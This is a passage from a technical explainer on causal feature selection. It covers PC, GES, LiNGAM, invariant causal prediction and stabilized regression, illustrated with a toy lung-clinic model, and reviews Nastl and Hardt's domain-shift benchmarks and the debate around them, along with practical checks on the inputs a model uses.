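1. Connect every pair of variables, then delete a connection if the two are independent given some set of others.
2. Find colliders. If two unconnected variables are both connected to a third, and become independent without conditioning on it, point both arrows at the third.
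3. Direct any other connection for which one direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

In the lung model, PC would correctly keep four connections and direct two of them, Y → S and W → S. It would leave A – X – Y without arrows, since the directions of those connections differ across the three possible graphs.

*Greedy equivalence search* (GES) scores each graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity. It adds connections until the score stops improving, then removes connections until the score stops improving again. With unlimited data that meet its assumptions, it returns the same partly directed graph as PC.

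*LiNGAM* (for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model") can determine the direction of every arrow in the causal graph if the relations are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Suppose that X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus independent noise that is also −1 or +1 with equal probability. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of −1 or +1, whatever X is. The best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.5·Y, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. The error is therefore independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction, from X to Y. If X and the noise both followed bell curves, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the method could not determine which variable is the cause.

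These algorithms usually assume that no unmeasured variable affects two measured ones. When that is false, PC can draw an arrow between two variables that only share an unmeasured cause. The FCI algorithm allows for hidden causes and selective data collection, but leaves more causal directions undecided. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2026) adapts the approach to find only the direct causes and effects of one target, since recovering the whole graph can take unnecessary computation.

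One mistake can also cause others. If PC wrongly deletes a connection, it may infer a collider that does not exist and use it to direct other arrows.

### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments can settle directions that data from one cannot. Severity keeps the same relation to its direct causes wherever its own equation is unchanged. *Invariant causal prediction* (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, uses this fact in reverse:

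1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Accept the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the inputs that appear in every accepted subset.

A simple version of the test fits a single regression to all the data and compares the prediction errors across environments. It rejects the subset if the errors differ significantly in mean or variance.

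The table applies ICP to three of the lung clinic's inputs. Each column compares the original clinic with another that differs from it in one respect. The results assume unlimited data.

| Subset | Workers breathe more smoke | A treatment reduces lung damage | The recorder adds 1 to cough scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | reject | reject | accept |
| A | accept | reject | accept |
| X | accept | accept | accept |
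| S | reject | reject | reject |
| A, X | accept | accept | accept |
| A, S | accept | reject | reject |
| X, S | accept | accept | reject |
| A, X, S | accept | accept | reject |
| **In every accepted subset** | **nothing** | **X** | **nothing** |

When the clinics differ in treatment, ICP correctly identifies lung damage as a direct cause. When they differ in smoke exposure, either A or X alone accounts for the difference in severity. These two subsets have no input in common, so ICP returns no inputs. When only the recorder differs, severity has the same distribution in both clinics, so even the subset with no inputs passes.

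ICP is cautious because it returns only the variables that all the accepted subsets share. The true set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and a test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Whenever the test accepts it, every variable ICP returns is a direct cause. ICP therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of returning no false causes, however many subsets it tests. This guarantee requires that the target's equation stay the same across environments and that no unmeasured variable affect both the target and its direct causes. It does not require faithfulness or knowledge of what differs between the environments.

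*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, ICP finds a direct cause exactly when the environments change either that cause or another ancestor of the target that the cause directly affects. Real environments often do neither for most causes. Small samples make ICP miss more causes, because a weak test accepts too many subsets and fewer inputs appear in all of them. The answer is also empty if the test rejects every subset, which suggests a hidden common cause or a change in the target's own equation. Looking at the list of accepted subsets as well as the final answer helps tell these cases apart.

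*Invariant ancestry search* makes better use of that list by taking the accepted subsets that would fail if any input were removed and returning every input that appears in any of them. When the clinics differ in smoke exposure, those subsets are A alone and X alone, so the method returns both. With unlimited data, everything it returns is an ancestor of the target, though not necessarily a parent. Its guarantee is weaker than ICP's, however. When the tests have too little data to detect differences, ICP errs toward leaving inputs out, but ancestry search can return inputs that are not ancestors.

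A builder who can run experiments can choose ones that make ICP more informative. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) show that a direct cause is in every stable subset once an experiment has changed it. They also show that any ancestor of the target is in at least half of the stable subsets. An input that appears in fewer than half, like the cough score in the last column, is therefore a poor candidate for the next experiment.

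Without experiments, different hospitals or years can serve as the environments. Peters and colleagues also allow splitting a single dataset by a variable that the target does not affect, such as a patient's year of birth. Splitting it by severity or cough score would invalidate the guarantee.

### Why the number of tests doubles with each input

Testing every subset of d inputs takes 2^d tests, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs, about a million for 20, and about a billion for 30. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) reports that the original software took 0.16 seconds for 6 variables, 340 seconds for 15, and more than an hour for 18. The paper's faster algorithm took 0.39 seconds for 21 variables.

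Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that just deciding whether a useful stable subset exists is NP-hard, even with linear relations and only two environments. If a shortcut like this were fast in every case, it would also give a fast method for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one, disproving the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP. *Greedy* searches, which change the subset one input at a time, avoid most of the tests, but *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) notes that they cannot go back to a change they have rejected, which makes them more vulnerable to a wrong test result.

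Peters and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. ICP can stop as soon as it accepts the subset with no inputs, or two subsets that don't overlap, because the answer must then be empty. If the builder assumes at most three direct causes, 20 inputs require only 1,351 tests. The builder can also estimate the Markov boundary first and test only subsets of that, although the estimate may miss a cause.

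Using the boundary can also make ICP's answer more informative. In the comparison of clinics with different smoke exposure, it removes A from the candidates. Every accepted subset then contains X (lung damage), so ICP returns X instead of nothing.

### The most predictive stable subset

For prediction, it may be better to choose the stable subset that predicts best than to keep only what all the stable subsets share. *Stabilized regression*, the method that Pfister and colleagues developed along with the stable blanket, estimates such subsets from data:

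1. Fit a regression for each subset of the inputs.
2. Score each one for stability across environments, and discard those below a cutoff.
3. Score the rest for accuracy, and keep those that predict about as well as the best.
4. Average the predictions of the regressions that remain.

Suppose the clinic also has the blood marker B, and only the cough recorder differs between environments. ICP returns no inputs. Stabilized regression finds that X and B together are stable and give half the error of X alone. Adding smoke exposure makes no difference with unlimited data, so the method may average the models with and without it. The result is again a mixture, because the blood marker is an effect of the disease. With enough informative environments, the method's choice approaches the stable blanket.

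The main risk is that the training environments do not include the change that matters later. If the cough recorder worked in every clinic in the data, the cough score would look stable and the method would keep it. Trying every subset also requires as many model fits as ICP requires tests.

Pfister and colleagues applied the method to 315 measurements of 3,939 proteins in the livers of mice on a low-fat or high-fat diet. The target was a protein involved in making cholesterol. They ran the method on random subsets of the data and counted how often it chose each protein. Many of the frequently chosen proteins belonged to the known cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. They also sorted these proteins by whether their relation to the target held under both diets. The overlap with known pathways supports using the method to find related genes, but it does not show which protein affects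 which.

Gu and colleagues propose a regression that can give unstable inputs partial weight. It penalises each input according to how much using it could make predictions vary between environments. With no penalty, it is an ordinary regression, and under suitable conditions a large enough penalty leaves only the causes. In their example, the task is to tell cows from camels when the background, grass or sand, matches the animal in 95 percent of photographs from one place and 70 percent from another. Ignoring the background protects against a place where the usual pairing is reversed, but it discards useful information wherever the background matches more than half the time.

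### Doubly robust and gradient-based selection

The method of Quinzan and colleagues, *doubly robust* selection, asks how much the best prediction changes when one input is missing. For input j, it estimates

χ_j = E[ (E[Y | all inputs] − E[Y | all inputs except j])² ].

The method splits the data into parts and uses some of them to fit models with and without the input. It then estimates χ_j on the part left out and keeps the input if a statistical test rejects χ_j = 0. Flexible models make systematic errors, so the method also fits a correction function for each model. The remaining bias depends on the product of the model's error and the correction's error, so it is small if either the model or the correction is accurate enough, and the method is named for this property.

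The selected inputs are the target's parents under three assumptions:

- the target is a function of its parents plus noise;
- the noise is independent of all the inputs;
- the target does not affect any input.

The inputs may affect one another in cycles or share hidden causes. But the last assumption is essential, as the lung model shows. With all four inputs, χ is highest for the cough score, an effect of the disease, at 0.5. It is 0.17 for both lung damage and pollen, and 0 for smoke exposure, so the method would select the whole Markov boundary. If the clinic first removes the cough score, only lung damage has a value above zero.

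Gradient-based methods gradually adjust numerical weights instead of searching through separate graphs. The version by Ling and colleagues trains a neural network to reconstruct each variable from the others, using a table of weights that represent possible arrows. A penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and a constraint rules out cycles. The method first discards inputs that seem irrelevant, then identifies the target's parents and children. It repeats the process for each child to find its other parents. It outputs the Markov boundary, sorted into these three roles.

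In simulations with 1,500 variables and 5,000 samples, the new method found 59 percent of the boundary, and 75 percent of the inputs it selected belonged there. EEMB, an algorithm based on independence tests, found 45 percent of the boundary, and 32 percent of its selected inputs belonged there. The new method took about ten minutes and EEMB about 1.5 seconds. With 50 variables and 1,000 samples, the two were almost equally accurate overall. These scores measure how well the methods found the boundary as a whole, so they do not show how reliably the new method separates causes from effects.

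Simulated data can also make causal directions look easier to find than they are. In the lung model, the variances increase along the arrows, from 1 for smoke exposure to 5 for the cough score. A method that fits squared errors can exploit this pattern, which disappears if the units change. Wan and colleagues rescaled every variable in their simulations to remove such clues.

The next table shows what each method would return for the original lung inputs with unlimited data. For methods that need two environments, the environments differ only in smoke exposure.

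| Method | Kind of answer | Answer for the lung clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB | mixture | X, S, W |
| PC, GES | partly directed graph | S is an effect; X is a cause or an effect |
| LiNGAM, if no noise follows a bell curve | full graph | X is the parent; A and X are the ancestors |
| ICP | parents only | nothing |
| invariant ancestry search | ancestors only | A, X |
| stabilized regression | mixture | X, S, W |
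| doubly robust selection | parents, if no input is an effect | X, S, W (wrong, because S is an effect) |
| gradient-based selection | mixture, sorted by role | X, S, W, with roles that may be wrong |

### How well estimated boundaries predict

Wan and colleagues found in simulations that most models predicted better with the true Markov boundary than with all inputs. They also tested whether this held when an algorithm estimated the boundary from the 1,000 samples in each task. In the table, *recall* is the share of the true boundary that the algorithm found, and *precision* is the share of its selected inputs that were in the true boundary. The last two columns show how often a model trained on the selected inputs beat the same model trained on all inputs.

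| Inputs | Algorithm | Runs completed | Recall | Precision | Ridge regression wins | TabPFN wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 98.9% | 0.33 | 0.83 | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 99.4% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 100% | 0.43 | 0.76 | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 | GES | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 99.4% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 35.4% | 39.1% |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 100% | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
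| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 100% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 98.9% | 37.4% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 98.9% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 58.0% | 1.1% |

In most tasks, TabPFN did better with all the inputs than with a selection, whichever algorithm made it. Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full set, but for ridge regression with 200 inputs, Grow-Shrink's selection almost always did. Ridge regression cannot drop inputs by itself, so it gains more from a rough selection than TabPFN does. The larger tasks also came from much sparser graphs, which may explain why recall was higher with 200 inputs than with 100.

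Computing time is one of three reasons Wan and colleagues give for the poor results. The true boundary helps most when there are more than 200 inputs, but GES completed only 9.4 percent of its runs with 80 inputs. They put the limit for the other two algorithms at around 200 inputs, although Grow-Shrink still took only about 8 seconds per task at that size.

Another reason is that the algorithms are designed to recover the graph rather than to predict well. They tend to leave out an input when the evidence for it is weak, but omitting a needed input usually reduces accuracy more than including a redundant one. Average recall never reached the roughly 0.8 required for TabPFN to benefit from selection.

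Any set of inputs that contains the boundary has all the available information about the target, so searching for the smallest such set gains little and risks missing useful inputs. A builder who mainly wants accuracy can use a more lenient threshold in the independence tests, which lets in more redundant inputs but misses fewer useful ones.

### A working procedure

No single method is reliable enough to decide which inputs to exclude, but a builder can combine several kinds of evidence.

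**Known time order narrows the possible graphs.** Before running an algorithm, it helps to forbid any arrow that would go back in time. In the lung model, knowing that workers breathed the smoke before their lungs were damaged rules out both graphs with an arrow from X to A, leaving only the true graph. Removing inputs that come after the target also makes doubly robust selection much safer. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) notes that in forecasting, the relevant boundary shrinks to direct causes, because inputs available at prediction time cannot be effects of a later outcome. But an input that precedes the target can still share an unmeasured cause with it, as yellow fingers do with lung cancer.

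It helps to run two methods that make different assumptions. PC and Grow-Shrink both rely on independence tests, so the same faulty test can mislead both. Doubly robust selection and ICP make a better pair if the data come from several environments. If doubly robust selection chooses an input and ICP does not, the input may not have varied across environments in an informative way, or a hidden cause may link it to the target. The builder can check any subset that ICP accepted without that input to see which other inputs took its place.

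**Repeating the selection on random parts of the data shows how stable it is.** For example, an analyst can draw half the patients from each clinic 100 times and count how often the method picks each input. The choice of an input picked 97 times depends less on the particular sample than the choice of one picked 55 times. Two nearly identical inputs may each appear in only about half the runs because either can replace the other, so the analyst should also count how often at least one of them appears. Resampling does not reveal wrong assumptions. If nobody recorded smoking, a method may select yellow fingers as a predictor of lung cancer in every run, even though they do not cause it.

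Some inputs will pass one selection method and fail another, or be selected in only some of the samples. The builder should keep these in a separate set, because labeling them as causes or non-causes would hide the uncertainty. As with inputs that experts disagree about, the builder can compare models with and without them, using data not used in the selection. Until then, a model meant only for prediction under unchanged conditions should usually include them, while a model meant to explain the outcome should leave them out.

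## Checking whether causal selection helped

The main argument for excluding non-causal inputs from a predictive model is that causal relationships still hold in new settings where other correlations fail. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks with real data. On every task, a model with all available inputs did at least as well in a new setting as a model restricted to causes.

### Sixteen tasks with a change of domain

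All the targets are yes/no outcomes, and the data come mostly from US surveys, hospitals and schools. Each task has one or more training domains and a test domain that the models never see during training. Six of them show the range:

| Target | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| income of at least $56,000 | eight US census divisions | New England |
| unemployment | people with a high school diploma or more | people without a diploma |
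| diabetes | white respondents | respondents of other races |
| high blood pressure | underweight or normal weight | overweight or obese |
| death in hospital | intensive care patients with other insurance or none | patients on Medicare |
| correct answer to a problem | about 700 schools | 10 other schools |

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on the causal inputs, on the longer list of arguably causal inputs, and on all the inputs. They used boosted trees such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to cope with a change of domain. Five of these methods were explicitly causal, including invariant risk minimization, which is designed to find a representation of the inputs from which the same classifier is best in every training domain. They tuned each method in 50 trials, using only data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main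 comparison and another 468,000 to check it.

In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs were the most accurate in both the training and test domains, although in some tasks their lead was within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal list came second, and those using the strict causal list came last. In seven tasks, models with only the causal inputs did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

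When the models moved to the new domain, accuracy dropped significantly less with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. It dropped significantly less with causal inputs only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal models again just predicted the more common outcome.

The causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal list in any of the eight tasks where they could run. Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any, and the ones they found were often doubtful. For example, the PC algorithm selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, and invariant causal prediction (ICP) selected having worked last week as a cause of unemployment.

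### How much accuracy the causal models lost

The accuracy gap between the causal models and the models with all inputs varied widely by task. In the income task, always predicting the more common answer is right for about 60 percent of people in New England. The best models with all inputs reached about 80 percent, and the causal models fell well short of that. In the diabetes and unemployment tasks, the best model and the constant prediction were within about one percentage point of each other, so causal selection could not have lowered accuracy much.

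Average figures are available from Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, who trained models on a subset of the same tasks with the same lists of inputs. These are their results for XGBoost:

| Inputs | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
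| all | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Going from the causal list to all inputs adds 7.1 points in the new domain, but the arguably causal inputs account for 6.8 of them. These include body mass index in the diabetes task and occupation in the income task, which few people would exclude as non-causes. Leaving out everything else loses only 0.3 points on average. For the standard neural network, the arguably causal list did slightly better in the new domain than all inputs (73.8 against 73.3 percent). Reddy and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen settings instead of tuning each model, so differences this small mean little.

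The result is therefore strong evidence against keeping only the inputs that everybody agrees are causes, but much weaker evidence against removing inputs that are clearly not causes. The two policies are hard to separate completely because an arguably causal input, such as current weight, can also be an effect of the target.

### Why effects of the target helped

Nastl and Hardt labelled some inputs anti-causal in five tasks. On their own, these inputs predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet in all five tasks, adding them to the causal or arguably causal inputs improved accuracy in the new domain.

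An input that doesn't improve accuracy by itself can still improve it when combined with other inputs, because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50 percent. About one in eight people in the diabetes training data has the disease. If high blood pressure doubled that risk, the probability would still be only 25 percent, and the model would still predict no diabetes. For somebody whose weight and age already put the risk at 40 percent, high blood pressure could push it past 50 percent and change the prediction.

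Some of these effects are also so close to the target that their relation to it can hardly change between domains. In the unemployment task, one anti-causal input is whether the person worked last week, and anyone who did is not unemployed, whatever their education. Such an input is close to target leakage, so the gain from using it is little evidence that effects such as symptoms would help.

### What the theory promises

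Nastl and Hardt write that their "findings don't contradict the theory", and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. If the inputs include every direct cause and the equation for the target stays the same, the theory guarantees that a model based on those causes has the smallest possible *worst-case* error when the inputs can change by any amount. It does not guarantee that the causal model will be best after an ordinary change. If the change is mild, a model that also uses the target's effects can be far more accurate.

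In their own simulations, the team shifted one kind of variable at a time by up to 10 units, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Models with all inputs were generally the most accurate. The exception was a large shift that affected only the anti-causal inputs, where the causal model was more accurate.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the available inputs might work so well. If two domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, and people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the other. The builder then only has to predict as well as possible. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists would not expect causal relationships to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

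Their results with ICP support the view that the assumptions failed. Six tasks had enough data and domains to run ICP, and in four it rejected every subset of the inputs, a sign of a hidden common cause or a change in the target's own equation. But the samples were large (over 120,000 people for income), so the test may have rejected some subsets over differences too small to matter for prediction.

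### Did the causal inputs stay stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the inputs labelled causal were often unstable. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's published charts of how much each input's relation to the target changed between domains, and chose the three tasks with the largest accuracy gaps: income, public health insurance and voting. The relation changed a great deal for place of birth and race in the income task, and for age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the public health insurance task, although all of these inputs were labelled causal. It changed little or not at all for many non-causal inputs.

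The full models therefore had more stable inputs to draw on in those three tasks, which explains why they did well. Machlanski and colleagues also infer that the unstable inputs were either mislabelled or affected by unmeasured common causes. A third possibility is that these inputs are true causes but look unstable because the charts take one input at a time, while the theory concerns all the direct causes together. Suppose that severity depends on lung damage and age. In a clinic with older patients, a given amount of lung damage goes with worse disease, so the relation between damage and severity looks unstable. Both inputs are still true causes, and severity depends on the two together in the same way in every clinic.

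They also ran a simulation to show when the causal model wins. In simplified form, the target is

y = a·x + s·r + noise,

where x is the causal input, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the training data. If x and r are independent and r and the noise have variance 1, the model with both inputs has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in the new domain. The model with only x has an error of 1 + s².

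| s in the new domain | Both inputs | Only x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Machlanski and colleagues tested the first and last rows, and the ranking reversed as expected. The formulas show that the ranking already changes at 0.5, when the relation has lost half its strength.

However, read as a structural equation, this equation makes r a cause of y, because r partly determines y. So the simulation shows that an input with an unstable relation to the target is risky whether or not it is a cause. That supports choosing inputs by stability more than it supports choosing them by causal role.

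One cause in the real data was harmful in this way. In the task about students' answers, models did better at new schools without the input recording which skill, such as rounding, a problem tests. The skill surely affects whether a student gets the answer right, but the mix of skills differed sharply between the training and test schools. This was the only task in which any of Nastl and Hardt's 500 random subsets of inputs did clearly better than the full set.

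### Hidden common causes and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden common causes, which are unmeasured variables that affect both an input and the target. If the distribution of such a variable differs between domains, the relation between the input and the target differs too, even if the input is a true cause. An input that merely reflects the hidden variable can then improve predictions because it provides information about that variable.

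A variant of the lung model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that age U, which nobody recorded, affects both lung damage X and severity Y, and that the clinic notes how grey each patient's hair is (G):

X = U + noise
Y = X + U + noise
G = U + noise

Age and all the noise terms have variance 1. The true direct effect of lung damage is 1, and grey hair has no effect on the disease. The last column gives the error in a second clinic, where patients are 3 units older on average.

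| Inputs | Weight on lung damage | Error in the first clinic | Error in the second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| X and G | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| X and 20 proxies like G | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| X and age itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Excluding grey hair because it is not a cause makes the model worse in both clinics, especially the new one. It also moves the weight on lung damage further from its true value. But if grey hair is kept, a chart of the model would make it look as if hair affects the disease, so the input needs a label such as "stands in for age".

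Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Error in new environments fell steadily as they added proxies for a hidden cause, up to 20, and as they made a single proxy less noisy. In another simulation, the target rose with the input within each environment but fell with it in the combined data. The model recovered the correct direction when it was given the average and spread of the input in each environment, because these figures contain some information about the hidden variable.

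The simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but the paper's evidence that it explains the real tasks is weaker. To measure instability, the team estimated how much information the domain gives about the target once the inputs are known. For seven of eight tasks, the estimate is between 1.88 and 2.13 bits, which is impossible because a yes/no target contains at most 1 bit. The team also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible hidden causes. Its suggestions, such as state welfare policies affecting who receives food stamps, are plausible but are not measurements.

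There is a problem with the theory as well. The paper states that if a hidden cause affects both inputs and target, and influence between inputs and target runs in only one direction, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(inputs; Y | environment) − I(inputs; Y | Ŷ),

where I is the information, in bits, that one variable provides about another. From this it concludes that models should learn relationships specific to each environment. The equation is not true in general. Imagine two clinics of equal size. In one, all the patients are old and have damaged lungs and severe disease. In the other, all are young and have healthy lungs and mild disease. Lung damage predicts severity perfectly in the combined data, so the left side is 1 bit. Within each clinic all the patients are alike, so the right side is 0. The proof assumes that opening a path between two variables always strengthens their association and that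 blocking one always weakens it, which is not the case.

Nastl and Hardt's own study provides better support. They removed non-causal inputs one at a time and found that accuracy in the new domain fell significantly without some of them, including the state of residence for predicting high blood pressure, the hospital for sepsis, and the survey year for income. They interpret these inputs as signs of economic conditions or of the population a hospital serves, so the inputs may be proxies for hidden causes.

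The way the tasks divide people can create a hidden common cause. The high blood pressure task trains on people of normal weight or less and tests on people who are overweight or obese, but body mass index is not among its 18 inputs. Obesity raises the risk of both high blood pressure and diabetes, and diabetes is one of the causal inputs. The task therefore omits a common cause that differs between training and testing, which violates the conditions under which a causal model should be stable. The unemployment task also divides people by education and leaves education out of the inputs. These omissions don't make the tasks unfair, because real users face missing causes too, but they make them a poor test of what happens when all the causes are available.

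### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of change?

Using a non-causal input lowers a model's benchmark score only if that input's relation to the target changes enough between domains. In the simulation above, a drop from 1 to 0.6 would not have been enough. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a condition called spurious correlation reversal, citing *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo. After a small change, they note, a model based on non-causal correlations may still outperform a causal model, whose benefits appear only after a larger change.

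If a benchmark contains no such change, better results with the full set of inputs show only that non-causal inputs were safe on that benchmark. Some of the 16 tasks do seem to contain large changes, since models using only anti-causal inputs did very badly on two of them, but the models using all inputs still performed best on those two.

Nastl and Hardt invite proponents of causal methods to respond with benchmarks in which correlations reverse, and mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on photographs of wild animals and of urban scenes. But such benchmarks can only show that causal selection helps when correlations reverse. To learn how often that happens, one needs domains that nobody chose for this purpose, and the 16 tasks come closer to meeting that requirement.

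Nastl and Hardt also cite a hospital database as a case where causal ideas may have helped. Nestor and colleagues trained models to predict deaths from records made in 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate, while those whose inputs combined different measurements of the same bodily quantity stayed accurate. Presumably the way staff recorded the biology had changed but the biology itself had not, as with the broken cough recorder in the lung model.

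None of the 16 tasks tests manipulation, because the people in the data were not responding to a model's predictions. In the light tunnel, where a follower deliberately altered some sensor readings, the model with all the inputs could do worst. The tasks also provide no training data from the new domain. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies the related problem of adapting a model to a new domain when data are limited.

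### Accuracy does not test an explanation

All the results so far measure only how often predictions are right, not whether the model's weights or SHAP values correctly describe what affects the target. A benchmark based on accuracy would rank the lung model with all four inputs first, despite its misleading weights.

In the unemployment task, an explanation could correctly show that a model relied on whether people had worked last week, but a reader who took this for a reason why people are out of work would learn nothing useful. Nastl and Hardt caution against applying their findings too broadly to causal inference.

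Their results do not show that the causal models' explanations are correct either. They note that hidden variables may affect both their causal inputs and the target. In the grey hair example, the model that uses only lung damage still overstates its effect by half, even though lung damage is a true cause. Explanations therefore need separate checks, which a builder can combine with the accuracy checks.

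### Comparing sets of inputs in unseen environments

The first check is to compare three models: one trained on all the inputs available at prediction time, one on only the causes, and one on the stable blanket or another set the builder expects to stay stable. Each should get the same amount of tuning. If the data come from five clinics, the builder can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each clinic has been the test set.

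A builder should choose settings using only the training clinics, as Nastl and Hardt did. If they pick the model that does best in the test clinic, they no longer have a new environment to test it in.

The comparison should include a constant prediction, because otherwise a causal model that gives everybody the same answer could seem stable. For yes/no targets with a rare outcome, plain accuracy is less informative than the area under the ROC curve or the average of the accuracies for cases with and without the outcome. In the diabetes task, even the best models scored less than 60 percent on this average, although they were right about more than 80 percent of people.

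The result in the worst clinic and the number of clinics matter as well as the average. With 10,000 patients in a test clinic, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, but that margin applies only to that clinic. An input that made no difference would still improve the results in both of two clinics 25 percent of the time by chance, and in all of five clinics about 3 percent of the time.

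### Scrambling or shifting a suspect input

Held-out clinics only contain changes that have already happened. To see what a new failure would do, the builder can shuffle one input's values among the patients in the test data and measure the error without retraining. A second model, trained without that input, shows what it contributes when it works. If a fraction q of future cases will have a useless value for the input, keeping it gives the lower average error as long as q is below

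(error without it − error with it) / (error when scrambled − error with it).

For the original lung model with all four inputs, the figures are:

| Input | Error with it | Error without it, after retraining | Error when scrambled | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, lung damage | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 17% |
| S, cough score | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 20% |
| W, pollen | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 33% |

Although the cough score harms the predictions more than any other input when it fails, it also improves them the most when it works. The table shows how much the model relies on each input, not whether that input is a cause, which is why scrambling lung damage worsens the predictions less than scrambling the cough score does.

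An input may be more likely to shift modestly than to fail completely. If every patient's cough score rises by d points, the model's error increases by 0.25·d², so it stays below the causal model's error of 1 until the shift reaches about 1.4 points. A builder can try a range of shifts, as Nastl and Hardt did in their simulations, and judge whether a shift large enough to change the ranking is realistic. If inputs would fail together, such as two readings from the same device, the builder should scramble or shift them together.

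### Checking the relation in each environment

The next check is whether the target has the same relation to the inputs at every clinic. One way to test this is to fit one model to the data from all the clinics, then fit a second with the clinic as an additional input. If the second model's predictions are noticeably better for new patients from these clinics, the relation differs between clinics. The size of the improvement is more useful than its statistical significance, because a very large sample will make even a trivial difference significant and a small sample can miss an important one.

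This check should cover all the model's inputs together. Testing the cough score alone after a bad pollen season would make a model that also uses the pollen level look worse than it is.

If the relation does differ, the builder may need to exclude inputs or add one that stands in for a hidden cause, as in the example with grey hair. The builder can add candidates one at a time and see whether the difference between clinics shrinks.

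### Comparing explanations before and after removal

Removing a suspect input and retraining shows how much the rest of the explanation depended on it. When the clinic removes the cough score, the weight on lung damage rises from 0.5 to the correct value of 1. When it removes grey hair in the other example, the weight rises from 1.33 to 1.5, further from the correct value. Both removals raise the weight, and only the causal graph shows that the cough score is an effect of the target while grey hair is a proxy for a common cause.

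A large change in the weights means the builder must justify the choice of inputs before publishing the explanation. If the weights hardly change, the input's causal role matters less for interpreting the other inputs' weights, although its own weight may still mislead. Refitting both models on random subsets of the data shows how much of the change is due to chance.

### Intervening to see whether the target moves

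An experiment is the most direct test of an explanation. In the model with all the inputs, predicted severity falls by 0.5 for each one-point drop in the cough score. To find out whether actual severity falls too, the clinic could give cough syrup to a random half of its patients. If the syrup lowers the score by 1 point and average severity is the same in both groups, the cough score's weight does not describe an effect on the disease.

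The trial must be large enough to detect the effect the model implies. Severity in the lung model has a variance of 3. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 at the usual 5 percent significance level, the clinic would need about 190 patients in each group. If the clinic measures lung damage before the trial and adjusts for it, the unexplained variance falls to 1 and the clinic needs about 63 patients per group.

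The treatment has to change the input without affecting the target in some other way. A drug that relieved coughing by healing the lungs would lower both the cough score and severity, so the score would look like a cause of severity.

Often nobody can run such a trial, but an input may change abruptly for other reasons, such as when a clinic replaces its cough recorder or a state changes who qualifies for a benefit. If the target does not change too, the input is probably not a cause, at least over the period observed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things may have changed at the same time.

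### When to restore an excluded input

For a model meant only to predict, an excluded input is worth reconsidering if it lowers the error in most of the unseen environments, does not make the worst one much worse, and is likely to fail less often than the break-even rate. If the clinic expects the cough recorder to fail for 5 percent of patients, restoring the cough score and pollen gives an average error of 0.63, compared with 1 for lung damage alone. At a 30 percent failure rate, the average error would be 1.25, so the score should stay out.

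Good test results do not justify using an input whose value will not be available when the model has to predict. They are also weak evidence about an input that people will have a new reason to falsify once the model is in use, because the test data come from before they had that reason. To test such an input, the builder would need a trial period in which people know how the model works and somebody checks the true outcomes.

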